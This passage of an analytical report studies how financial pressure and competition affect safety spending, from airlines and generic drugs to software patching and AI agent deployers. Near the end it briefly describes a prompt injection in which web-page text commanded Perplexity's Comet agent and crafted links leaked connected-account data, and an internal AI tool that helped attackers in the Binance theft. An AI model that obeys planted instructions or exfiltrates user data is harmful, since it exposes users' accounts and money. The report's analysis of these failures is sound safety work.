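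The evidence on financial distress is stronger because it covers many industries, including airlines, and sudden changes in companies' access to cash. According to Stamolampros, Noronha and Singal found more accidents at airlines with weaker bond ratings. Phillips and Sertsios found that distressed airlines mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals. Dionne and colleagues found some evidence that debt affects accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. Debt may therefore do little harm until a company is close to failure.

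In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that manufacturers with more debt or a higher risk of financial distress were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe.

Debt alone could be a sign of bad management, so Kini and colleagues also studied two outside shocks that cut cash flow across whole industries. The results supported the same conclusion. They then examined the financial crisis that began in 2007. Companies with more debt due at its start, when borrowing became difficult, went on to have more recalls. These tests measure financial distress, since the companies needed cash when it was hard to get.

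Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety. A company has to find and admit a fault before it can recall the product, so a careful company could recall more products than a careless one. If companies in financial distress avoid recalls because they are expensive, the effect of debt on product safety would be larger than the effect measured from recalls.

Injury records avoid some of these problems. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, combined the accounts of 2,251 American companies with injury records from about 25,000 of their workplaces between 2002 and 2009. A rise of 22 percentage points (one standard deviation) in a company's ratio of debt to assets was associated with 5.6% more injuries the next year, and 6.5% more injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day.

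They reached these figures by comparing each workplace with itself over time, as Rose did with airlines, and by removing changes that affected a whole industry or state. Injuries depended on earlier debt but not on later debt. The opposite would be expected if injuries had drained companies' cash and forced them to borrow.

Cohn and Wardlaw found that companies with higher cash flow, the closest measure in their data to a profit margin, had fewer injuries. But this link disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time, and only the link between debt and injuries remained. The same kind of comparison had strengthened the link between profit and safety in the smaller airline sample.

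To test whether cash itself affects safety, they studied three events that changed how much money some companies had. The table shows the estimated effect of a change in yearly cash flow equal to about 15% of a company's assets.

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Those with foreign profits to bring home at a 5.25% tax rate instead of 35% | 8.7% fewer with more cash | Less certain when compared within the same industry |
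| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those with large debts due within a year | 11.9% more with less cash | The comparison companies were already on a different trend |
| Oil price changes, 2002–09 | Oil producers, at their workplaces outside the oil business | 8.4% fewer with more cash | Only 150 workplaces at 19 companies |

The actual events were smaller than this. The tax holiday gave the company that owned the average affected workplace a windfall of about 4% of its assets, which implies about 2.4% fewer injuries. Each of the three tests has a flaw, but the flaws differ and so do most of the companies affected, so all three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

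Safety spending is easy to cut when cash is short because its benefits take years to appear and are hard for managers to measure. Safety specialists told Cohn and Wardlaw that tight budgets were a major obstacle to making workplaces safer. After an explosion at a BP refinery in Texas killed 15 workers in 2005, federal investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

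Companies pay part of the cost of injuries, because injured workers take time off and people expect higher wages for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each extra injury costs a company about $99,000, though they warn that the figure depends on many assumptions. If it is roughly right, companies short of cash are giving up safety measures that would have saved them money later. That would fit the theory that a shortage of cash can stop a company from buying a safeguard it wants.

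Lenders can add to the pressure to cut costs. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workers suffer more injuries and illnesses after their company breaks the terms of a loan. The breach gives lenders more power over how the company operates, and they press for lower costs.

An earlier study by Filer and Golbe, by contrast, found that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the study was small and did not compare the same companies over time. They also point out that a company short of cash may make cuts that raise the risk of injury without breaking any rule. An inspector can check whether a machine has a guard but may not notice that a crew is tired and untrained.

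### Trucking

Trucking is in some ways a closer parallel to AI agents than aviation is. Many small companies sell much the same service, and crashes often harm people in other vehicles. But the evidence linking trucking companies' finances to safety is weak. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, Beard found in 1992 that companies with higher share valuations had fewer violations at roadside inspections.

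A low share valuation can reflect low profits, heavy debt or poor prospects, so Beard's study measures general financial weakness. It does not isolate thin margins or measure competition. It also leaves out businesses without traded shares, including the owner-drivers who might be under the most pressure.

Violations are also a doubtful proxy for crashes. A truck with bad brakes is presumably more dangerous, but workplace research shows that companies with more debt can have fewer recorded violations yet more injuries. Beard's result is consistent with the evidence from airlines and factories but adds little to it.

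### What carries over to AI agents

The evidence is most worrying for small deployers and those short of cash. A start-up with three months of money left has the same reason as a cash-strapped manufacturer to put off a safeguard that would pay for itself in two years. Many start-ups raise money from investors and have little debt, so the number of months until they run out of money would be a better guide to which ones are at risk than their debt ratio.

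Thin margins at solvent companies seem to matter less. Rose found an average of about 1% more accidents for each percentage point of profit margin lost, and Cohn and Wardlaw found no link between cash flow and injuries when they compared each workplace with itself over time. But these companies operated under safety rules that limited how much they could cut spending on safety. No safety inspector checks a refund agent's tests before release or takes the agent out of service when it fails. Regulators can fine a business whose agent breaks consumer law, but only after the harm has happened.

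Rose's results fit two explanations for why large airlines were less sensitive to their margins, and how much this matters depends on which is right. If the reason was that the FAA watched large airlines more closely, deployers of every size might behave like the small airlines, or worse. If it was that large airlines could borrow more easily, large deployers would have little trouble keeping their safeguards when prices fall.

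Airline operating margins also can't be compared directly with those of deployers. An airline that closes can sell its aircraft, so it could avoid most of the costs counted in its operating margin by shutting down, which makes that margin fairly close to its price premium. A deployer can't sell the months of work that went into an old version of its agent, so it can have a premium to protect even when it makes no profit, as the refund agent does at 90 cents a ticket. A zero margin would therefore be a worse sign at an airline than at such a deployer.

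In other ways airlines have more reason to be careful than companies that sell AI agents. Pilots share the risk of a crash, and factory workers can ask for higher pay if their job is dangerous. A stranger who receives fraudulent links from a hijacked agent has no such influence over the company that sold it. If companies cut safeguards for their own workers even when this loses them money, they are unlikely to better protect strangers whose losses cost them nothing.

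Deployers can also cut safeguards faster than airlines can. An airline that hires less experienced pilots or delays buying new aircraft may not see the effect for months or years, but a deployer can turn off a fraud check in minutes and turn it back on when its finances improve. A price war could therefore cause damage much sooner than in aviation, though the damage would be easier to stop.

Error rates could fall even if competition between deployers was causing harm, because better models could make agents safer every year, as better technology did for aircraft. Deployers with thin margins might still cause more harm than they would with healthier ones. To detect this, researchers would have to compare deployers in the same year, as Rose compared airlines. They would need each company's accounts and a reliable count of its agent's serious mistakes. As with aviation incidents short of a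 crash, outsiders would learn of many of these mistakes only if the company reported them.

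## Hidden quality in generic drugs, hospital data and software

Plane crashes are public, but a retailer may use a refund agent for years without learning that an attacker could have taken it over. In a price war, quality that buyers cannot see is the easiest kind to cut. The closest parallels are generic drugs, hospital records and software, where buyers also have trouble telling careful sellers from careless ones.

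### What buyers can find out, and when

Economists classify a product's qualities by when buyers can judge them. Buyers can check search qualities before they pay, such as an agent's price, the languages it handles and how quickly it answers. They learn experience qualities by using the product. Credence qualities may stay unknown even after long use, so buyers have to trust the seller. Hidden quality is quality that buyers cannot judge before purchase and often cannot judge afterwards. It includes all credence qualities and many experience qualities.

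Where an agent's failures fall on this scale depends largely on how common they are. Suppose an agent pays a wrong refund on one in every 500 tickets. A retailer that tests it on 2,000 old tickets and checks the answers will almost certainly find a mistake. A wrongly refused refund is harder to spot in daily use, because the shopper may give up without complaining.

Rare destructive actions are much harder to catch. Suppose a careless agent wipes a customer's account once in every 500,000 tickets, and a careful one does so once in every 2 million. A retailer with 100,000 tickets a year has an 82% chance of getting through its first year without a wiped account if it uses the careless agent, and a 95% chance with the careful one, so a year without one is weak evidence that its agent is careful. The deployer knows much more if it serves a hundred retailers of this size, because it can expect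 about 20 wiped accounts a year from the careless agent and five from the careful one.

A weakness that an attacker could exploit doesn't cause errors at a steady rate. The agent may work perfectly for years because nobody has attacked it, then fail for every customer at once. Even then the retailer may not find out, because a thief who copies a customer list leaves the original in place. The retailer can hire testers to attack the agent before buying it, but if they don't succeed, the retailer learns only that the agent withstood those particular attacks.

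| Failure | Trial on 2,000 old tickets | First year, 100,000 tickets | Kind of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund, once in 500 tickets | 98% chance of at least one | About 200 cases | Experience, or search with a good trial |
| Wiped account, once in 500,000 tickets | 0.4% chance of at least one | 18% chance of at least one | Experience for large retailers, close to credence for small ones |
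| Weakness an attacker could exploit | Visible only if testers find it | Visible only if someone attacks and leaves traces | Credence |

### Why good manufacturing earns no premium in generic drugs

Generic drugs are the clearest case of a low-margin product with hidden quality. A generic is a copy of a medicine whose patent has run out. It must have the same active ingredient and form as the original, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve it, but factories still differ in quality. Ball (2025), who studies manufacturing at Indiana University, told a Senate committee that one company may use well-trained staff and premium ingredients while another makes the same drug with badly calibrated machines and suppliers who cut corners. He said that virtually nobody in the supply chain can tell the two companies' products apart.

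Patients also learn little about a drug's quality by taking it. If a patient's blood pressure stays high, the pill may be weak, but the dose may also be wrong or the patient may have missed a few days.

Hospitals buy many of their generics through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate contracts for many hospitals. According to the FDA's report *Drug Shortages* (2019), these buyers know little or nothing about which factory made a drug, because manufacturers keep that confidential. Inspections show only whether a plant meets the legal minimum, not how far it exceeds it. Buyers therefore can't tell which manufacturer is better, so they choose by price. Some contracts let the purchasing organisation leave if a rival offers the drug for less.

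Suppose a company spends 20 cents a vial on a backup production line and closer monitoring, and charges $5.20 instead of $5.00. To the hospital, its vial looks identical to one that costs 20 cents less. The penalty for poor manufacturing is also weak. A supplier that runs out usually has to pay the difference between its price and the price of a replacement. If a replacement costs $8, a supplier with a $5 contract owes $3 a vial. Patients suffer most when nobody has any vials left, but in that case the supplier may owe nothing.

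The FDA concluded that drug shortages have three main causes: manufacturers of old drugs earn too little to keep investing, buyers don't pay extra for reliable manufacturing, and complex supply chains and approvals slow the recovery when a factory stops. It examined 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. Manufacturing or quality problems preceded 62% of the shortages, while unexpected demand accounted for 12% and natural disasters for 5%.

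Prices often fell before a shortage. For 86 of the 163 drugs, revenue had been falling by 12.9% a year and prices by 2.5%. Among similar drugs that stayed in supply, revenue fell by 3.3% a year and prices rose by 2.9%. The FDA seems to have grouped the 86 drugs partly by these trends, which would exaggerate the contrast. The other 77 drugs had no such decline, so falling prices can't explain all the shortages.

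Reliable manufacturers also gained little when a rival's production broke down. Only 18% of the drugs had a price rise of at least 50% that lasted six months, so a company could seldom earn back the cost of a spare production line.

Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, cut its payments for injectable drugs, which gives a better test of low prices because the cut had nothing to do with how well any particular factory worked. Yurukoglu and colleagues, whose study the FDA summarises, found that shortages then rose more among drugs with many Medicare patients and among those whose manufacturers' prices fell furthest. They suggest that lower prices gave companies less reason to invest in capacity and reliability. A government study from soon after shortages peaked in 2011 instead attributes them to companies rapidly expanding their product ranges without building more capacity, which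 left factories running close to their limits.

Prices can be very low even when few companies sell a drug. In research that the FDA cites, 40% of generic markets had a single manufacturer and the median market had two. For each drug that ran short, an average of three other companies had approval to sell it but weren't doing so. The median product brought in about $300,000 a quarter. Modernising a plant can cost more than $100 million, though one plant makes many products. A small deployer of AI agents has the same difficulty paying for a test suite.

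### Harm from cheaper drugs

Shortages leave patients without a drug but don't show that anyone took a bad one. For evidence of direct harm, Ball and four colleagues, led by In Joon Noh, compared generics from India with American ones. They matched drugs by active ingredient, form and how patients took them, then counted reports of serious harm, such as hospitalisation, disability and death. The study covered 2,443 drugs, and those from India had 54% more such reports, according to ScienceAlert.

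The Kelley School of Business, where Ball works, explained when it announced the study that older generics were responsible for the result. Price competition is fiercest for these drugs. John Gray, another researcher on the study, said that this pressure may lead to production and supply problems that compromise quality. According to IBJ's *Study co-authored by IU researcher finds generic drugs made in India have more severe adverse events*, he also stressed that India has good manufacturers and the United States has bad ones.

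This comparison is between countries, not between high and low margins, so regulation could explain part of the difference. The reports of harm are also incomplete, though Ball argues that random gaps would tend to hide a difference, not create one. Doctors seldom know where a pill came from, so suspicion of Indian drugs probably didn't inflate the count.

Regulation did differ, because the FDA has traditionally inspected American plants with little or no warning but given plants in India weeks or months of notice. It then tried unannounced inspections in India. Ball and colleagues found that the same plants had nearly 250% higher odds of getting the worst grade when inspectors arrived unannounced. If 10% of announced inspections had ended in that grade, about 28% of unannounced ones would have done so. Advance notice can therefore mislead even a strict inspector, which is a separate problem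 from vehicle inspectors being lenient to please customers. A retailer that tells a deployer which test it will run gives the deployer a similar chance to prepare.

Buyers seem to care about quality when they can see it. In an experiment with thousands of participants, Ball and colleagues showed consumers and pharmacists drug labels with a country of manufacture and a quality rating of up to five stars. Both groups preferred a five-star drug from China or India to a three-star drug from the United States or Canada. But the choices were hypothetical, and a purchasing organisation negotiating for hundreds of hospitals might still take the cheapest drug.

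Someone would have to pay for the ratings. Clark (2026) told the same Senate committee about a case in which independent chemical testing took weeks to reach a conclusion that had otherwise taken years. A laboratory can measure a drug's quality, but buyers may not know it because none of them has commissioned a test. Many weaknesses in agents are hidden for the same reason. A single retailer may not think it worth paying for thorough adversarial testing of an agent it could replace next year, but a hundred retailers could share the cost.

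### Data breaches in competitive hospital markets

Patients can judge a hospital's rooms and waiting times but not how well it protects their records. In *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012) tested whether competition makes hospitals more careful with those records. They compared the number of data breaches reported in some 380 US urban areas between 2006 and 2011, about 200 in total, with how concentrated each area's hospital market was.

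Their measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the sellers' market shares, which they based on hospital beds. A higher number means less competition. Five equal hospitals have 20% each, so the index is 5 × 20², or 2,000. For four equal hospitals it is 4 × 25², or 2,500, and for a monopoly it is 10,000. The average area scored about 4,000, well above the 2,500 at which American competition authorities then considered a market highly concentrated.

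Markets that scored 100 points higher on the index had 5% fewer breaches, after adjustment for the number of beds, population, income and how long the state had required hospitals to disclose breaches. By this estimate, a market with four equal hospitals would have about 25% fewer breaches than one with five.

Gaynor and colleagues suggest that hospitals under competitive pressure move money from data protection to things that patients notice. As a partial check, they looked at three expensive signs of quality: training programmes for doctors, links with a medical school and membership of a council of teaching hospitals. All three were more common in competitive markets. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish that hospitals took the money from data protection.

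The cross-sectional study compares different places over the same period and does not follow each place as competition changes. Cities with many hospitals differ from towns with one or two in ways the adjustments may miss. For example, the cities may attract more thieves or have more journalists to report a breach. A market with four hospitals also has 20% fewer institutions that can suffer a breach than a market with five. Larger hospitals have more breaches each, which offsets part of that difference, but the number of hospitals could still explain some of the result.

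Analyzing individual hospitals avoids this counting problem but gives weaker evidence. A 100-point higher index was associated with 0.7 to 1.8% lower odds of a breach, depending on the adjustments, and only the estimate with the fewest adjustments was statistically significant. Gaynor and colleagues didn't measure profits, so they can't show whether hospitals with thin margins were the ones that cut security.

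Competition also gives hospitals a reason to protect patient data if patients leave those that lose it. In *The Market Effect of Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that had breaches with similar ones that had not, using a sample of 761. A breach had no detectable effect on patient numbers over the next 12 months. But hospitals with more breaches over three years had significantly fewer outpatient visits and admissions afterwards, though only in competitive markets.

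The size of the effect is hard to believe. The estimates for all hospitals imply that each breach in the previous three years was associated with 20% fewer outpatient visits and 46% fewer admissions. Hospitals with repeated breaches may have had other problems that drove patients away.

The definition of a competitive market also matters. Kwon and Johnson counted a hospital as being in one if it had between 1.4% and 17.6% of local patients. Hospitals with larger shares lost no detectable number of patients after a breach, presumably because patients had few alternatives. Neither did hospitals with smaller shares, even though they must have had many rivals. Kwon and Johnson suggest that breaches at these smaller-share hospitals received little media coverage. If so, patients leave only when they have heard about the breach and have another hospital to go to.

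Competition could cause more breaches and make them more expensive. A hospital that spends $1 million on a new maternity ward may attract patients this year. Spending the money on security would prevent a loss of patients that would come slowly, and only after a breach. Managers who need patients now may choose the ward even if security would be the better investment over five years. A deployer can likewise choose a feature that wins next month's contract over a filter that might prevent an attack.

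Hospitals also buy software, and as buyers they resemble the retailer that buys a refund agent. Marti (2024), in *Competition and Cybercrime*, found that American hospitals do not appear to choose their electronic record systems for security. They tend to follow their purchasing organisation or the largest hospitals nearby. After a breach they add security tools but don't switch record systems, so the software company keeps their business.

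Marti also found a danger in having too few software suppliers. Hospitals that used the same record system as other large hospitals had more breaches. A likely reason is that an attacker who finds one weakness can reuse it against every customer, which makes a popular system a more attractive target. This doesn't contradict Gaynor and colleagues, who measured concentration among hospitals, not their suppliers. But Marti's finding means that a market with a few profitable deployers could be more dangerous than one with many poor ones, even if each of the few spends more on security.

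### How quickly software companies fix known flaws

A software company's care is easier to measure once someone has reported a flaw to it, because researchers can count the days until it releases a patch, an update that fixes the flaw. Studies disagree about how competition affects patching speed, partly because they define competition differently.

Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws that several companies shared, for instance because they used the same code. Companies patched faster when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw, and also when it affected companies in other markets.

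The two effects have different causes. When one company releases a patch, it discloses the flaw, and attackers can exploit it in products that other companies haven't fixed. This disclosure threat exists whether or not the companies compete. Direct rivals also risk losing customers, who can see which company was slow and switch. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), an earlier version of the study, estimated that the threat of disclosure brought patches forward by about 24 days and competition by about 52 days.

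Web browser makers, by contrast, patched flaws more slowly when they had more competitors. *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) examined 586 cases in which a browser's maker learned of a flaw and fixed it between 2007 and 2016. The average patch took 100 days, and patches came about five days sooner with one fewer competitor in the market. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with data from 2009 to 2018.

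Jo explains this with a model in which browsers are free and users choose only by security. Each browser wins a share of the users who are willing to switch, equal to its share of all the browsers' security. Its maker earns a from each user, and a security level of s costs φs²/2, where φ measures how expensive security is. If B is the fraction of users who never switch, each of n equal browsers does best by choosing

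s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

With eight browsers instead of four, each maker chooses a security level 24% lower. The cost of security is fixed, like that of safety training in Tsoy's model, so a maker with a smaller market share has less revenue to cover it. A monopolist in Jo's model spends nothing on security, because it has no competitors to win users from. Loyal users also weaken the incentive to spend. If half of all users never switch, each browser's security level is 29% lower than if all users were willing to switch.

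The data partly support this last prediction. When a browser had at least 40% of the market, having fewer rivals no longer sped up its patches and may have slowed them, though this was statistically significant under only one of Jo's two methods.

Evidence from browsers applies only partly to a price war between deployers. Browsers are free, so more competition cannot lower their price, and their makers earn money from search advertising. Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of the 586 cases, so the results depend heavily on Microsoft. All browsers also face the same number of competitors at any time, so the study has to compare different periods. It adjusts for a steady trend, but the result could still be distorted if Microsoft changed its security policy in the same years that the number of browsers changed.

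### Whether public disclosure explains the difference

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publicly disclosing a software flaw made the company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

Jo also found that patches came about 49 days sooner when disclosure happened on schedule. That figure probably overstates the effect of disclosing on schedule, because fast patches could also cause punctual disclosure. The programmes that reported these flaws generally kept them secret until a patch was available or a deadline had passed, but they did not apply their deadlines strictly. A programme could publish on time if the company fixed a flaw in 30 days, but might wait if the company took 200 days.

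Disclosure may explain why competition helped in the studies of shared flaws. Once a rival has patched the same flaw, customers can compare how quickly each vendor patches. Adding another browser to the market doesn't by itself allow that comparison. If Microsoft knows about a flaw found only in Internet Explorer and users don't, they can't switch browsers in response to a slow patch, however many alternatives they have.

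This still wouldn't explain why patches were slower when there were more rivals. Jo adjusted for disclosure and the pattern remained, so something else must be the cause, perhaps each maker's smaller share of the market. Disclosure also isn't the only thing that matters for shared flaws, since Arora and colleagues estimated a separate and larger effect of direct competition. None of these studies tests whether competition works better when flaws are public than when they are secret, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

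Competition is probably more likely to speed up repairs to AI agents when a flaw affects several deployers at once. Suppose two refund agents run on the same model, and a researcher publishes a hidden instruction that takes control of both. Retailers can try the instruction and see which deployer blocks it first. If the flaw is instead in one deployer's connection to a retailer's order system, that deployer may be the only one that knows how long the flaw went unfixed.

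A company that patches its software quickly can still release it with more bugs. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company that can release software early and fix it afterwards. In the model, a monopolist releases later, with fewer bugs. With two competitors, the one whose product offers more value releases earlier and with more bugs, but spends more on patches. A study of patching speed would count that company's repairs but not the extra bugs it released. Its customers may still be better off overall, because they get useful software sooner. Releasing early and patching later is worse when the software can move money, because a patch doesn't recover refunds that an AI agent has already paid to a thief.

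## What companies that deploy agents now spend and do

Researchers can use public records to measure how quickly a software company releases patches, but for AI agents they depend mostly on what developers choose to disclose. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects those disclosures for 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025.

The Index chose its agents from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue broad goals, change things outside the conversation and adapt to new tasks. It also needed either a large following or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or had joined one of several AI safety and transparency schemes. And it had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming skills. These rules leave out agents that companies build for themselves and agents sold for a single job.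 A specialised refund agent wouldn't qualify, but the Index includes Salesforce's Agentforce, which a retailer could use to build one.

### What developers disclose

Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found documented outside testing for only three agents (Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex) and no information about outside testing for 23. Four agents had a system card (a report on the developer's safety tests) that covered the agent as well as its underlying model. All four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which train their own models.

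The Index has eight fields on safety and social impact for each agent. Products that automate business tasks, the group closest to the refund agent, had the most gaps in these fields.

| Type of agent | Agents in the Index | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants that can use tools | 12 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 66% |

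A developer may have safeguards that the Index doesn't show. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information about a safeguard, and "None" only when they confirmed that it was missing. HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, hired a security firm to attack its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. The researchers ran no tests of their own. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

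If buyers rewarded published test results, careful developers would publish them, and buyers would grow suspicious of developers who didn't. Few developers publish, so buyers may not be asking for results, publishing may have drawbacks (it can help attackers, for instance), or the results may be poor. We can't tell from the Index which of these explanations apply.

A developer may also rely on the model provider's tests. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by pointing to the underlying model. But the provider's tests don't cover a retailer's own rules, such as its refund limit.

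Platforms for building agents often leave the safeguards to their customers. Seven of the 13 business products describe guardrails that customers can set up but document no sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance made a similar choice in August 2026, when it began to let AI agents trade on users' accounts. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that the service has no built-in limit on losses, only limits that users can set. A loss limit is a simple rule that costs almost nothing to run, but an exchange would lose the fee on each trade the limit stopped.

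Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from June and July 2025, which found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents. They warn that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. The figure also measures only use, so it doesn't show how many of those companies test an agent before giving it access to customers' money.

### Two failures with cheap remedies

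Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, carries out tasks on websites for its users. According to Staufer and colleagues, it does not ask for approval once a task has begun, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent stops before sensitive steps such as a purchase. In 2025 security researchers found that malicious text on a web page could work as a command to Comet, and that specially written links could extract data from services the user had connected. Perplexity has published research on resisting such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no sandbox or outside testing for Comet.

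A pause for approval before data leaves a connected account would have made the second attack harder. If the pause takes ten seconds and comes up in one task out of five, it adds an average of two seconds to each task. It would cost Perplexity almost nothing to run. However, people choose a browser agent to avoid interruptions, so Perplexity might lose users to a rival that never asks for approval.

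In the second failure, the AI tool was itself meant to be a safeguard. Coinkite, a Canadian company, makes Coldcard, a device that stores the keys to people's bitcoin. It used AI tools to review the device's software, and they missed a flaw in how components worked together. Thieves then stole more than $100 million in bitcoin, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), which is also an AI-written summary.

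Coinkite lacked an effective test of the components together. It is unclear whether people also reviewed the code, or what a better review would have cost. If a specialist firm had charged $200,000, or 0.2% of the loss, the review would have been worth buying even with only a 1% chance of preventing the theft. But the bitcoin belonged to Coinkite's customers. If the company expected to pay for only a tenth of their losses, that 1% chance would have been worth $100,000 to it, half the price of the review.

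### The Binance theft

Binance had far more money to spend on security than most deployers, and more to lose. Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from it on 29 October 2026, partly by using one of its own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a job, and put him through several rounds of fake interviews, ending with a coding test that contained malware.

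On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of one currency, XRP, within four minutes and then moved on to others.

Binance's account doesn't make clear how much the AI tool could do by itself, so it may not strictly have been an agent. The tool evidently helped the attackers get from one engineer's machine to systems that other people controlled. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes the security executive Ori Segal, who argued that the tool was the only new part of the attack and that the other steps needed no AI.

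A tight limit on access is the missing safeguard that matters most here. On 28 November Binance's co-chief executive said the company had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). Staff will now see only the information their jobs require, and three outside firms will audit the company's security. It isn't certain that the attackers used the loosened permissions. If they did, Binance had done what the six government agencies warned about, giving an AI system broad access to reduce friction.

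Limits like these cost little money. Suppose a security specialist outside the wallet team had to approve every new script that could move funds, and each approval took 15 minutes at $100 an hour. Approving a thousand scripts a year would cost $25,000. (Approval by another wallet developer might not have helped, since the attackers controlled two of those developers.) The bigger drawback is that engineers would have to wait for each approval. Tighter permissions would also make the AI tool less useful to them.

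Binance had deployed more than 100 AI models against scams and fraud, according to the OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), though these mainly protected users from swindlers. The company also says it had stopped 57 threats with suspected links to North Korea during the year.

Binance also had a financial reason to be careful. In its *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, it promised to cover all the losses from its own funds. By 3 November it and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, which left roughly $3.45 billion missing. A company that can promise to pay such a sum isn't short of cash or judgment-proof (too poor to pay for the harm it causes). The theft therefore shows that money and a strong incentive do not guarantee a basic safeguard. If the loosened permissions did contribute, the pressure came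 from a hurry to adopt AI, which a rich company can feel as strongly as a poor one.

We can't judge from one theft whether rich companies are safer on average. Attackers spent five months on Binance because it held billions of dollars, and they wouldn't have made the same effort for a small exchange. A fair test would compare how much exchanges of different sizes and margins lose for each dollar they hold. Binance's resources did help after the theft. It rebuilt the affected systems and retired the engineers' credentials, as Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, and its customers have been promised full repayment. Customers of a small deployer that lost the same share of its assets might get nothing.

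### Finding flaws has become cheaper than fixing them

AI is lowering the cost of some safeguards, most clearly the search for security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its most capable models so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic itself also searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. It publishes a ledger of these reports.

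VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reviewed the ledger as of 2 November. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, of which the ledger marked 217 as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) counted another 4,866 that were with maintainers but not marked as fixed. The September figures below come from an earlier VulnCheck post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

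| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Fixed, by Anthropic's wider count | 421 | 629 |

The last two rows measure different things. Anthropic (2026) counts a flaw as patched if the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that VulnCheck used the narrower figure and that it sells vulnerability data. The choice of figure greatly affects the trend. VulnCheck stresses that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in two months, while the wider count rose by 208.

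Even on the wider count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, and the models produced 57 new findings for every new fix. Some delay is normal because patches take time to write, but Anthropic describes human checking as the step that limits the rate. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94% of them, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers after this review. Another 3,225 went to maintainers directly and may include false alarms.

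The maintainers then have to check the reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still awaiting a verdict, according to VulnCheck. The models also tend to overrate severity. Among flaws that both sides had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

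Cornelißen runs a much smaller search, covering 15 projects rather than 680, that checks every finding and documents how to reproduce it before reporting it. By his own count, maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 findings reported. Fewer projects are far easier to deal with, but the result suggests that careful checking before a report makes a fix more likely.

Companies that own the code and employ engineers appear to fix it faster. Anthropic says that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Anthropic sells the models used to find these flaws, so it has a reason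 to highlight successes. Such repairs don't appear in the public ledger, so the ledger is a poor guide to what a well-staffed software company can do.

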